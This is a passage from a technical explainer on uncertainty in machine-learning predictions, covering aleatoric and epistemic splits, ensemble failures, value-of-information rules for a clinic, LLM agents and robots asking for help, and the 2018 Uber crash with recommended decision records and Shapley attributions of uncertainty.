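At a probability of 0.30, the entropy is 0.88 bits. The system splits this into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The rest is the epistemic part, known as the mutual information. It is how much finding out which model was right would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

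For patient A the average is also 0.88, so nothing is left over. For patient B, a prediction of 0.10 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and one of 0.60 has 0.97 bits. The average is (3 × 0.47 + 2 × 0.97) / 5, or about 0.67, which leaves about 0.21. The system can report that choosing between the models would not make A's outcome any easier to predict. For B, it can report that finding out which model is right would remove about a quarter of the uncertainty, on average.

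The aleatoric figure of 0.67 bits is an average and would not be correct whichever models are right. B's uncertainty would fall to 0.47 bits if the models that give 0.10 are right, but it would rise to 0.97 bits, more than the system started with, if the models that give 0.60 are right. A doctor would therefore learn more from the five probabilities than from either split, and the system should show them, especially since no model gave B a probability of 0.30.

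Both splits can also understate ignorance. If an ensemble were so large and varied that it gave a patient every probability from 0 to 1 equally often, its predictions would reveal nothing about the patient's risk. Yet only 28% of the uncertainty would count as epistemic under the entropy split, and only a third under the variance split. If half the models predicted 0 and half predicted 1, the figure would be 100% under both. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) uses this pair of cases to explain what the entropy split measures. The epistemic part depends on how far the predictions lie from their average, and predictions at 0 and 1 lie as far from it as possible.

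### Costs and failures of the main methods

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. The builder leaves dropout on after training and runs the same patient's data through the network many times, so that the random switching produces a range of predictions.

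Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the possible weights, called the prior, and use the records to update it. The system then makes predictions with many sets of weights drawn from the updated distribution. No one can calculate the updated distribution exactly for a large network, so builders approximate it. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights that ordinary training found. Variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the updated distribution.

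| Method | Training | Work for each patient | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | One full training per model | One run per model | Misses how other records would have changed the predictions |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One training | Many runs of one network | The range depends on a dropout rate that the builder sets, and dropout itself can bias predictions |
| Bayesian approximation | From one training plus a short extra step to much more, depending on the method | Usually several runs with different weights | Often covers only one of many solutions that fit the records, and depends on a prior that is hard to justify |

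Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, measured the failure listed for deep ensembles. They used a simulation to draw 20 fresh datasets and trained networks from 10 random starts on each, which showed how much predictions vary with both the data and the random start. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks captured only the variation from the random starts. Bootstrapping, which trains each network on a resampled version of the records, should capture some of the variation from the data, but it still gave too low a figure in their experiments.

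More elaborate methods are not reliably better at detecting wrong answers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured each method's AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary single network's. Newer methods did not beat ensembles or dropout, apart from two that train a network to output its own uncertainty directly.

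### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If the two parts of the split measured different things, some cases would score high on one and low on the other. For each of the 12 methods in their study that produce a range of predictions, Mucsányi and colleagues split the entropy for each photograph and ranked the photographs by each part. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, so a photograph with a high aleatoric score nearly always had a high epistemic one.

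Some of the correlation is genuine, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and so the networks know less about them. The researchers estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45. They got much better separation from two unrelated scores, whose correlation was only 0.15. One was the uncertainty of an ordinary network, and the other was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a photograph lies from the training photographs in the network's internal representation. But the distance score had an advantage, because the researchers had tuned it on the same kind of corrupted image that they used to test for epistemic uncertainty. Its lead vanished when they made the corruption one level stronger.

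This makes a single pair of figures hard for the clinic to interpret. The clinic can always use arithmetic to divide B's 0.21 into 0.15 and 0.06, but only testing can show whether the 0.06 measures the system's ignorance. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures mostly did not measure ignorance.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong answer. Jiménez and colleagues showed this in a simulation where the true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on one side of the data and is smooth but noisy on the other. A sound method would report high epistemic uncertainty for the oscillating part and high aleatoric uncertainty for the noisy part. The ensemble's networks all smoothed the oscillations away, because training favors simple curves. In that region their predictions were wrong, but they disagreed little and greatly overestimated the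 noise. Each network estimates noise from the size of its own errors, so it cannot separate a systematic mistake from chance. The researchers found the same problem in a real dataset.

Suppose three in ten patients with scans like A's have a faint mark that only the disease causes, and none of the clinic's five models can detect it. All five would give a probability of 0.30. The split would attribute the whole 0.21 to chance, although a better model could tell the sick patients from the healthy ones. Alamri and colleagues produced this effect in a two-outcome problem where they knew the true probabilities. The smallest networks stayed more uncertain than they should have been even with 20,000 training cases. Larger networks removed the excess uncertainty, but anyone who had seen only that more data did not help would have blamed noise.

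Young shows that training can erase the disagreement between models that should warn of missing knowledge. In a noisier version of the earlier example, a child's risk is either 0.10 or 0.90, depending on a hidden fact about which adult records contain no information. An ensemble that represented this ignorance would have half its models at 0.10 and half at 0.90. But the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.50, so thorough training moves every model there. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 nats (about 0.53 bits) throughout, but the ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 after training 3,000 times as long. A calibration check would not catch the failure, because half of the children would turn out to be sick, matching the predicted risk of 0.50.

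This collapse applies to models trained across many simulated problems, which lets training find the best hedge. The clinic's ensemble learns from one fixed set of records, so it is closer to a linear model with more weights than training cases, which Young also analyses. The training data don't determine some combinations of that model's weights, so each model in the ensemble keeps its random starting values for those combinations. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the variance between the models, even though the evidence is the same. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 training cases and 256 models, the ensemble's variance matched the true variance only when the starting weights happened to have the right scale.

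Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty that could be reduced, because every method they tested underestimated it. However, Young's linear model shows that an ensemble can also overestimate it. Real networks lie somewhere between the extremes Young studied, so builders can use the lower bound only as a rule of thumb. Jiménez and colleagues also recommend checking separately for systematic error, on cases held out from training or with the help of experts.

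### Testing estimates against a known answer

Researchers usually judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty indirectly, for example by checking whether they are higher for data unlike the training data. A method can pass such a test for other reasons, and a perfect estimate could fail it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They check whether the estimate identifies the cases where the model does worse than the best possible predictor would.

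Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*) created data for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, using three families of functions and four patterns of noise. Since they knew how the outcomes were generated, they could work out which functions remained plausible after a given set of training cases. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss the model should expect compared with knowing the true function, averaged over the plausible functions.

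With squared error, epistemic uncertainty under this definition is the variance of the plausible answers plus the squared distance between their average and the model's own prediction. Suppose that, given the records, a patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.60, and every model in the ensemble predicts 0.30. The plausible risks average 0.45 and each lies 0.15 from that average, so their variance is 0.0225. The prediction is also 0.15 from the average, which adds another 0.0225. The epistemic uncertainty should therefore be 0.045, but the ensemble's estimate is zero because its models all agree.

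Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods. Most followed the spread of plausible answers more closely than the full quantity, so they missed the model's own bias, as Jiménez and colleagues had argued they would. Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes and variational latent Gaussian processes came closest to the right answer. Both build on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for estimating a range of functions that fit the data. This suggests builders can measure the two parts better than the common methods do. But all the tests used tables of data and numerical outcomes, so the ranking may not apply to scans.

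### Whether to keep the distinction

The idea that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part is older than its use in machine learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to modelling work in the 1990s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) became the standard survey. Critics have since questioned whether the two terms have definite meanings. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog post, argues that popular definitions of the terms directly contradict each other.

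Lack of knowledge is hard to separate from chance partly because the boundary between them depends on what has been measured. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a builder can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, supposedly the irreducible kind, by measuring another feature of each case. Among the clinic's 200 patients with a score of 0.30, taking account of the hospital lowered the average variance from 0.21 to about 0.176, so some of the apparent chance came from not knowing the hospital. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that the aleatoric category includes both this practical randomness, like that of a die roll, and the randomness of quantum mechanics, which is part of the theory itself.

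*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the most developed case against the distinction. Researchers want to know at least four things: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much collecting more data would help, how accurate the model is, and how much the outcomes themselves vary. With only two terms for all four, they end up treating different quantities as the same. For example, they use "aleatoric" for both the variation in real outcomes and the average entropy of the models' predictions. B's 0.67 bits is the average entropy of five predictions, which may not match how much outcomes vary among real patients like B.

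The paper instead proposes measuring uncertainty by the expected cost of the best action. This measure equals the variance when the cost is squared error, and the entropy when the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The reducible part of the uncertainty is how much new data is expected to lower the expected cost. To calculate it, the builder must state how they will collect the data and how the model will learn from it.

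With the clinic's own losses, the uncertainty is 17.5 for both patients. If the system could find out which of B's five predictions was right, the best action would have an expected loss of 10, whether the answer was 0.10 (send home) or 0.60 (treat). Knowledge could therefore remove 7.5 of B's 17.5, which is a reason to consider gathering more information before acting. All of A's 17.5 would remain. These figures are in the same units as the harm and money at stake, so a doctor can compare them with the cost of a test, which she can't do with 0.06 or 0.21 bits.

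The paper also tested the entropy split on models simple enough to calculate exactly. After only a few observations, the epistemic part was often far from how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty. The error shrank as observations accumulated. The split is thus least reliable when data are scarce, as with patients like B, for whom the clinic needs it most. The epistemic part can still help choose which data to collect next. In the paper's experiments, it was a better guide than total entropy, probably because it tracks how much the model will learn from the next observation.

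Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). As Alamri and colleagues summarise the argument, uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated set-up, which specifies what may change: the amount of data, the facts recorded about each case, or the kinds of model allowed. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the failures critics describe are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

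This defence is a good answer to the complaint that the boundary moves, because the hospital example is no longer a paradox once the builder says whether the system may use the hospital. But it defends only the concept, and most of the evidence above concerns the estimates. If the flawed frameworks include the entropy split and ensemble disagreement, which many systems use, a builder who accepts the defence still can't assume that B's 0.06 is accurate.

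The decision-based approach has the same problem. To estimate how much new data would help, a system generally must simulate those data with its own model. An ensemble whose members wrongly agreed on 0.30 would predict no benefit from learning more, whether the clinic measured the benefit in bits or in losses. The approach also requires knowing the losses in advance, and a company that sells one system to many clinics may not know them.

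Both sides agree that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what may change, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* even requires the builder to specify how new data will be collected. They disagree largely about whether to keep the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Alamri and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the words but always naming the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. That is the most useful rule for a system that has to explain itself, because "epistemic" alone does not tell a doctor or a builder what to do. More records help only if they include the kind of patients the system is uncertain about. Young shows that if children make up a tiny share of new records, the system learns almost nothing about them until it has collected enough records to include a few.

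Under this rule, the system would report for patient B, "The five models disagree because the records include few patients like this one. More such records would probably change the estimate." For patient A, it would report, "The five models agree on 0.30, and more records of the same kind are unlikely to change it. Using a fact that the system currently leaves out, or a better model, might still change it."

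## Choosing an action so that the reasons can be read back

The clinic's system can now report that its models agree about patient A and disagree about patient B, but it still has to choose an action for each patient. It does this with the expected-cost rule, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. If the system stores the numbers, a doctor can repeat the arithmetic later and see why it chose each action.

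### The treatment threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient is sick. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of 100p, and treatment has an expected cost of 25(1 − p). Treatment is the better choice when:

25(1 − p) < 100p
25 < 125p
p > 0.20

For any pair of costs, the threshold is the cost of needless treatment divided by the sum of the two costs. Here it is 25/125, or 0.20, so both patients, at 0.30, are above it.

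The same arithmetic shows what would have reversed the decision. With a 0.30 probability of disease, the system would have sent the patient home if the loss assigned to needless treatment had been above about 43, or if the loss assigned to a missed disease had been below about 58. A doctor who thinks a loss of 25 for needless treatment is too low for a frail patient can see how far she would have to raise it to change the decision.

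### Paying for a specialist's review

Suppose the system can also send a case to a specialist for a fee of 3. The specialist determines which of the ensemble's five models are right, but not whether the patient is sick. The system considers each model equally likely to be right.

All five models give patient A a probability of 0.30, so the review will not change it and treatment will still be the better choice. Asking for the review first would raise the expected loss from 17.5 to 20.5, so the system treats A at once.

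For patient B, the review will leave a probability of either 0.10 or 0.60. At 0.10, the best action is to send B home, with an expected cost of 10 (100 × 0.10). At 0.60, it is to treat B, also with an expected cost of 10 (25 × 0.40). The fee raises this to 13, which is still less than the 17.5 expected from treating B at once, so the system asks the specialist. The two patients have the same probability of disease, but the system treats one and refers the other, and it can give the reason for each choice.

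The value of information is how much finding something out before acting lowers the expected cost. The review lowers it by 7.5 for B and by nothing for A, so the system should get B's review if it costs no more than 7.5.

Disagreement between models does not by itself make a review worthwhile. If B's five estimates had been 0.25, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35, all would have been above 0.20, so the review would have changed the probability but not the action, and the expected cost would have stayed at 17.5. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that an AI assistant's question has no positive value, apart from any side effects of asking, if the answer doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. Permission matters because a system may need to ask for a patient's consent even when the answer will tell it nothing about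 the disease.

### What the calculation assumes

The costs have to be complete and on the right scale. The choice between treating a patient and sending them home depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes, but the choice to pay for a review depends on the size of those costs. If the mistakes cost 10 and 2.5, the threshold would still be 0.20, but B's review would be worth only 0.75, so the system would not pay the fee of 3. The fee also has to include any harm from waiting. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that it can be hard to know what the costs should be.

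The probability has to be right for the individual patient, and the clinic cannot confirm that from its records. Zhao and Ermon consider a forecaster who gives a range instead of a single figure. If B's true risk is between 0.10 and 0.60, the true expected cost of treatment is between 10 and 22.5. If the true risk is outside its range, the expected cost of any action whose cost depends on the outcome is also outside the range calculated for it. A wide range is more likely to contain the true risk but may not settle the choice. With this range, the expected cost of sending B home is between 10 and 60, so either action could be better.

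The calculation also assumes that one of the five models is right. Suppose a faint mark shows which patients like A are sick, but none of the five models uses it. A specialist who could see the mark would save the whole 17.5, but the system would still calculate that asking about A was worth nothing.

Specialists also make mistakes. If the specialist picked the wrong group of models one time in ten, B's expected cost after the review would be 12.75, or 15.75 with the fee, which is still lower than the expected cost of treating at once. If the specialist's accuracy falls below about 84%, the review is no longer worth its fee of 3.

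Finally, the rule assumes that the clinic wants to minimize its average loss. A clinic that wanted to limit the worst possible result would treat everyone, because the worst result of treatment is a loss of 25, compared with 100 for sending someone home. The explanation would be different, because the probability would have played no part in the choice.

### Abstention thresholds

Many systems use a simpler rule. They act when their confidence is above a fixed level and otherwise abstain, either by declining to act or by passing the case to a person. The right level depends on the costs. Suppose the clinic could buy a perfect test for the disease at a cost of 5. Testing is better than sending the patient home when 100p is more than 5, and better than treating the patient when 25(1 − p) is more than 5, so the system should test any patient whose probability of disease is between 0.05 and 0.80.

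A rule to act whenever the system is at least 90% sure would choose the wrong action for some of these patients. It would send home a patient with a probability of 0.07, at an expected cost of 7, although the test costs 5. It would test a patient with a probability of 0.85, although treating immediately has an expected cost of 3.75.

The test would be worth ordering for both A and B, because it reveals whether the patient has the disease. The specialist's review removes only the uncertainty about which model is right, so it helps only B. A threshold on the probability of disease could not select B alone for review, because both patients have a probability of 0.30.

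### Questions from language-model agents

AI agents built on language models face the same choice when a user's request is incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight to London may not have mentioned a budget or a preferred departure time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give an agent a procedure for deciding whether to ask:

1. Estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, and find the value of the best action under those estimates.
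2. For each possible question, predict the answers and how likely each one is.
3. Revise the estimates for each answer, and find the value of the best action again.
4. Average these values over the answers, then subtract the value from step 1 and the cost of asking.

The agent asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts.

The researchers tested this on a guessing game with unequal stakes. Naming the right animal out of 100 was worth 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15 was worth 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Using the same threshold for animals and diseases means it must be wrong for at least one of them. Across all tasks and question penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings.

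The procedure gives an agent a readable reason for each question, but that reason depends on the language model's own estimates of what the user wants and how they will answer. The agent also plans only one question ahead, so it will act at once if no single question is worth asking, even if two questions together would be.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds the option of acting first and letting the user correct the result. This suits an assistant that might fetch the wrong cup, since the user can send the cup back, but it suits the clinic less well because a correction cannot undo needless treatment.

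To judge an agent's questions, a tester needs to know which missing facts mattered. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each task into an optimisation problem and hides some of the facts. A solver then calculates exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best decision. The tester can then tell an agent that failed to ask about an important fact from one that learned the fact but planned badly. The method works only for problems a solver can handle, but it doesn't rely on people's opinions about which questions were sensible.

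### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should consult a person. Its system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and the system keeps those above a cutoff set using 400 example scenarios. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person and asks which one to carry out.

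In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a person, with instructions that revealed only some of the person's preferences. With KnowNo, plans succeeded in 76% of trials, and the robot asked for help at 58% of steps. With a simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, the robot needed help at 72% of steps to achieve the same success rate. Without help, plans succeeded in 41% of trials. In a kitchen task, the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. The method still met its target, but the robot had to ask for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

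The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same source as the examples, that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The list of remaining options is a useful explanation because it shows the person what the robot could not decide between. But it doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, because the same cutoff applies whether the mistake would put a block in the wrong place or set fire to a microwave.

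Robots like this can ask for help too often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) attribute this to training the language models without taking the conformal sets into account. They trained a small model with an added penalty whenever a wrong action passed the cutoff alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, with the same success rate of 98.7%. At a 96% target, the reduction was smaller, from 14.4% to 13.3%.

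Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A model that handles both images and text describes the results in words, then gives a probability to each distinct result and to "none of the above". After the conformal step, the robot does one of three things:

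- If one movement remains, it carries out the movement.
- If several options remain, it asks what the user meant, for example whether to use the left or the right hole.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls, and it learns from the correction.

The type of uncertainty therefore determines the type of help. In a task where the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 16% under an older method that asks for help when an ensemble's proposed movements differ. Those differences often don't matter, because there are several good ways to pick up a cup. The clinic has the same reason not to pay for a review when all five models favour treatment. The experiments were small, with 40 trials for each task.

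### Explicit rules and learned policies

The clinic's system stores its probabilities and costs separately and applies a stated rule to them. Many other systems learn a policy, which maps inputs directly to actions, by imitating people or by trial and error. A learned policy might treat A and refer B just as the clinic's system does, without containing numbers such as 0.30 or 25 that a log could record.

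An observer can sometimes infer from a policy's choices the losses it assigns to different errors. If it starts to treat patients once their risk passes 0.20, it behaves as if a missed disease were four times as bad as needless treatment. But this inference assumes that the policy's risk estimates match the observer's. A policy that treats patient A might estimate the risk at 0.30 and assign a loss of 100 to a missed disease and 25 to needless treatment, which puts the threshold at 0.20. Or it might estimate the risk at 0.15 and assign losses of 225 and 25, which puts the threshold at 0.10. Someone who saw only the treatment could not tell which. Stating the losses in a language model's instructions doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may not use them.

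An explicit rule also has drawbacks. Someone must write down the costs and defend them, and the rule explains only the step from the probability to the action. The network that produced the 0.30 may be as hard to understand as any learned policy.

The two approaches can work together. In Yuan and colleagues' system, a learned policy proposes movements and an explicit rule determines whether to carry one out. A log could record the options, their probabilities and the cutoff, but not why the policy proposed a particular movement.

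### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what the system had done. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

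The system used the classification to predict where an object would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. The system also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
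|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

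The woman was walking across the road throughout. Each time the system reclassified her, it erased the evidence of her movement, so until 1.5 seconds before impact it predicted that she would stay out of the car's way. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

By design, the system then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

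These braking rules implied a judgement about how bad different outcomes were, but nobody had stated it in a form that others could check. The rules gave no weight to hitting someone at a lower speed, and the NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. An expected-cost rule would have required a number for how much worse one outcome was than another. If, for illustration, hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing, and braking would prevent the collision, then by the formula used for the clinic's threshold, the car should brake once the probability of a collision exceeds about one in 1,000.

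The published timeline gives one classification and one predicted path at a time. The repeated switching suggests that the system was unsure, but the timeline doesn't show what probability the system gave to "pedestrian", or to any path across the car's lane. Those probabilities would have helped investigators distinguish two faults. If they were close to zero, the part of the system that interprets sensor data had failed to recognise the danger; if they were substantial, the planning part had failed to act on it. Recording the probabilities would not have prevented the crash unless the system had also used them to decide when to brake.

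Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the tracking change alone would have helped.

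The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The system's design relied on her help in an emergency, so its safety depended on how likely she was to be ready to take control. KnowNo's guarantee similarly depends on a person answering correctly.

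### What a decision record should hold

The NTSB could reconstruct the sequence because the car had stored its classifications, predictions and plans. Even so, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, Uber supplied the summary of the data and a playback of the sensor information. A record is more useful if an outsider can read it without the company's help. For the clinic's two patients, the core of such a record could look like this:

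| Entry | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Estimates from the five models | 0.30 from all five | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.60 |
| Costs: missed disease, needless treatment, review | 100, 25, 3 | 100, 25, 3 |
| Expected cost of sending home | 30 | 30 |
| Expected cost of treating at once | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Expected cost of asking first | 20.5 | 13 |
| Action | Treat | Ask the specialist |
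| A change that would have reversed the choice | A probability below 0.20 from all five models | A review fee above 7.5 |

The record should include the rejected actions because doctors will ask about them. For example, a doctor may ask why the system didn't request a second opinion on A. The table shows that the review would have carried a penalty of 3 and changed nothing. If the system never considered a review, the record should make that clear, because the true answer would then be different.

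The record also needs some entries that don't fit in a table of costs:

- the time, the version of the software, and the scan and records that the system used
- any information that was missing or that the system discarded, such as the pedestrian's earlier positions
- the past patients against whom the clinic checked the probability
- who set the costs, and when
- any rule that overrode the calculation, such as Uber's one-second delay
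- what the specialist answered, what the system did next, and how the patient fared

The system should save these figures when it acts. If the clinic retrains the models a month later and runs B's case again, it may get different probabilities, and those would not be the reason for the original referral.

B's case needs a second entry once the specialist replies. If the models that gave 0.10 turn out to be right, the system will send B home, and the new entry should show 0.10 and refer back to the review. Otherwise a doctor who finds only the original 0.30 will think the system broke its own rule.

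## Tracing the uncertainty to parts of the input

The decision record for patient B shows that the five models disagree, but not which parts of B's data cause the disagreement. A doctor would want to know, because a poor scan is a reason to take another one, while an unusual finding may be a reason to ask a specialist. Most methods for finding the cause adapt feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the model's output. They divide up the uncertainty instead of the prediction, and the two can depend on quite different parts of the input.

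If a patient's age raises all five models' estimates by 0.05, age accounts for 0.05 of the average estimate but none of the disagreement, because the models would differ just as much without it. If a symptom raises two models' estimates by 0.15 and lowers the other three by 0.10, the changes cancel out, so the symptom accounts for none of the average estimate even though it is a source of disagreement.

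An ordinary attribution can also miss the inputs that determine how much an outcome varies by chance. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) describes an outcome that follows a bell curve centred at X with a standard deviation of Z. The best prediction is X, so an ordinary attribution gives Z no credit, even though Z determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from the prediction.

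### Shapley values for patient B

A feature's Shapley value is its share of a total, found by averaging the feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed. Watson and colleagues apply Shapley values to entropy, and the builder can choose to divide the total entropy or only its aleatoric or epistemic part. The same calculation works for the disagreement between B's models, which was 0.06 in the variance split.

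Suppose it matters that B's scan is blurred and that it shows a rare lesion. To hide one of these facts, the system replaces it with values from other patients and averages the resulting disagreement.

| Facts about B that the system keeps | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 |
| Blurred scan only | 0.02 |
| Rare lesion only | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.06 |

There are two possible orders:

- Blur first, then lesion: the blur adds 0.01 and the lesion adds 0.04.
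- Lesion first, then blur: the lesion adds 0.03 and the blur adds 0.02.

The blur's share is the average of 0.01 and 0.02, which is 0.015. The lesion's share is the average of 0.04 and 0.03, which is 0.035. The shares add up to 0.05, the difference between the models' disagreement about B and the 0.01 that the system finds when it hides both facts. They therefore explain why the models disagree more about B than about a typical patient, but not the initial 0.01.

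With d features, the general formula is:

share of feature j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the uncertainty when the system keeps only that set. With 40 features, there are more than 500 billion such sets, so builders estimate the shares from a sample.

Watson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of v. The first is how unsure a person would be who knew only the features in S. The second is how unsure the full model is, on average, about patients who share those features. The table uses the second meaning, which is why the figure can rise as the system reveals more about B. The choice of meaning affects what we can conclude from the shares. Under the first meaning, the researchers prove that a feature leaves the uncertainty unchanged for every patient if and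 only if it carries no information about the outcome beyond the features already in S. This theorem does not cover the second meaning, which their experiments use because the first would require a separate prediction model for each set of features.

### What B's shares leave open

The blur's share does not show whether a sharper scan would settle B's case. The table implies that the disagreement would average 0.04 if the clinic could give B a scan of ordinary quality and change nothing else, which is a fall of 0.02, not 0.015. But a new scan would change more than the sharpness. It might show that the lesion is harmless, and all five models might then give 0.10. Or it might show the lesion clearly and leave the models as divided as before, because few past patients had a lesion. The clinic can find out only by taking the scan, or by looking at past patients who had both a blurred scan and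 a sharp one.

The shares also don't show whether less disagreement would change the action, since models can disagree and still all favour treatment. A builder who cares about the action could instead divide among the features the 7.5 that the specialist's review is expected to save. The Shapley calculation works for any quantity that the system can recompute with features hidden.

The shares also depend on which patients' values replace B's. If the system combines B's lesion with a scan quality or an age that never occurs alongside it, the models have to make predictions about patients unlike any in their records. Watson and colleagues advise caution with attributions in such cases and leave the choice of patients to the builder, so two builders could give B's lesion different shares without either making a mistake.

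### Disagreement that comes from pairs of features

The blur alone adds 0.01 and the lesion alone adds 0.03, but together they add 0.05. The extra 0.01 comes from the combination, perhaps because a blurred image of a rare lesion is harder to read than an image with only one of these problems. The Shapley calculation splits this amount equally between the two features, so a doctor who sees only 0.015 and 0.035 cannot tell that the combination added anything.

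Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, keep the combinations separate. They first explain each model's prediction with an ordinary attribution method. They then calculate how much each feature's contribution varies from model to model, and how the contributions of each pair of features vary together. Suppose B's five estimates break down like this:

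| Models | Part from the blur | Part from the lesion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Two models | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The variance of the blur's part is 0.0024, and the variance of the lesion's part is 0.0384. Their covariance, which measures how far the two parts rise and fall together, is 0.0096. It counts twice, once for each order of the pair:

0.0024 + 0.0384 + 2 × 0.0096 = 0.06

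The pair adds to the disagreement because the models that give more weight to the blur also give more weight to the lesion. If those models had given less weight to the lesion, the covariance would have been negative and the pair would have reduced the disagreement. These figures divide the whole 0.06, whereas the Shapley shares divide only the excess over a typical patient, so the two sets are not comparable.

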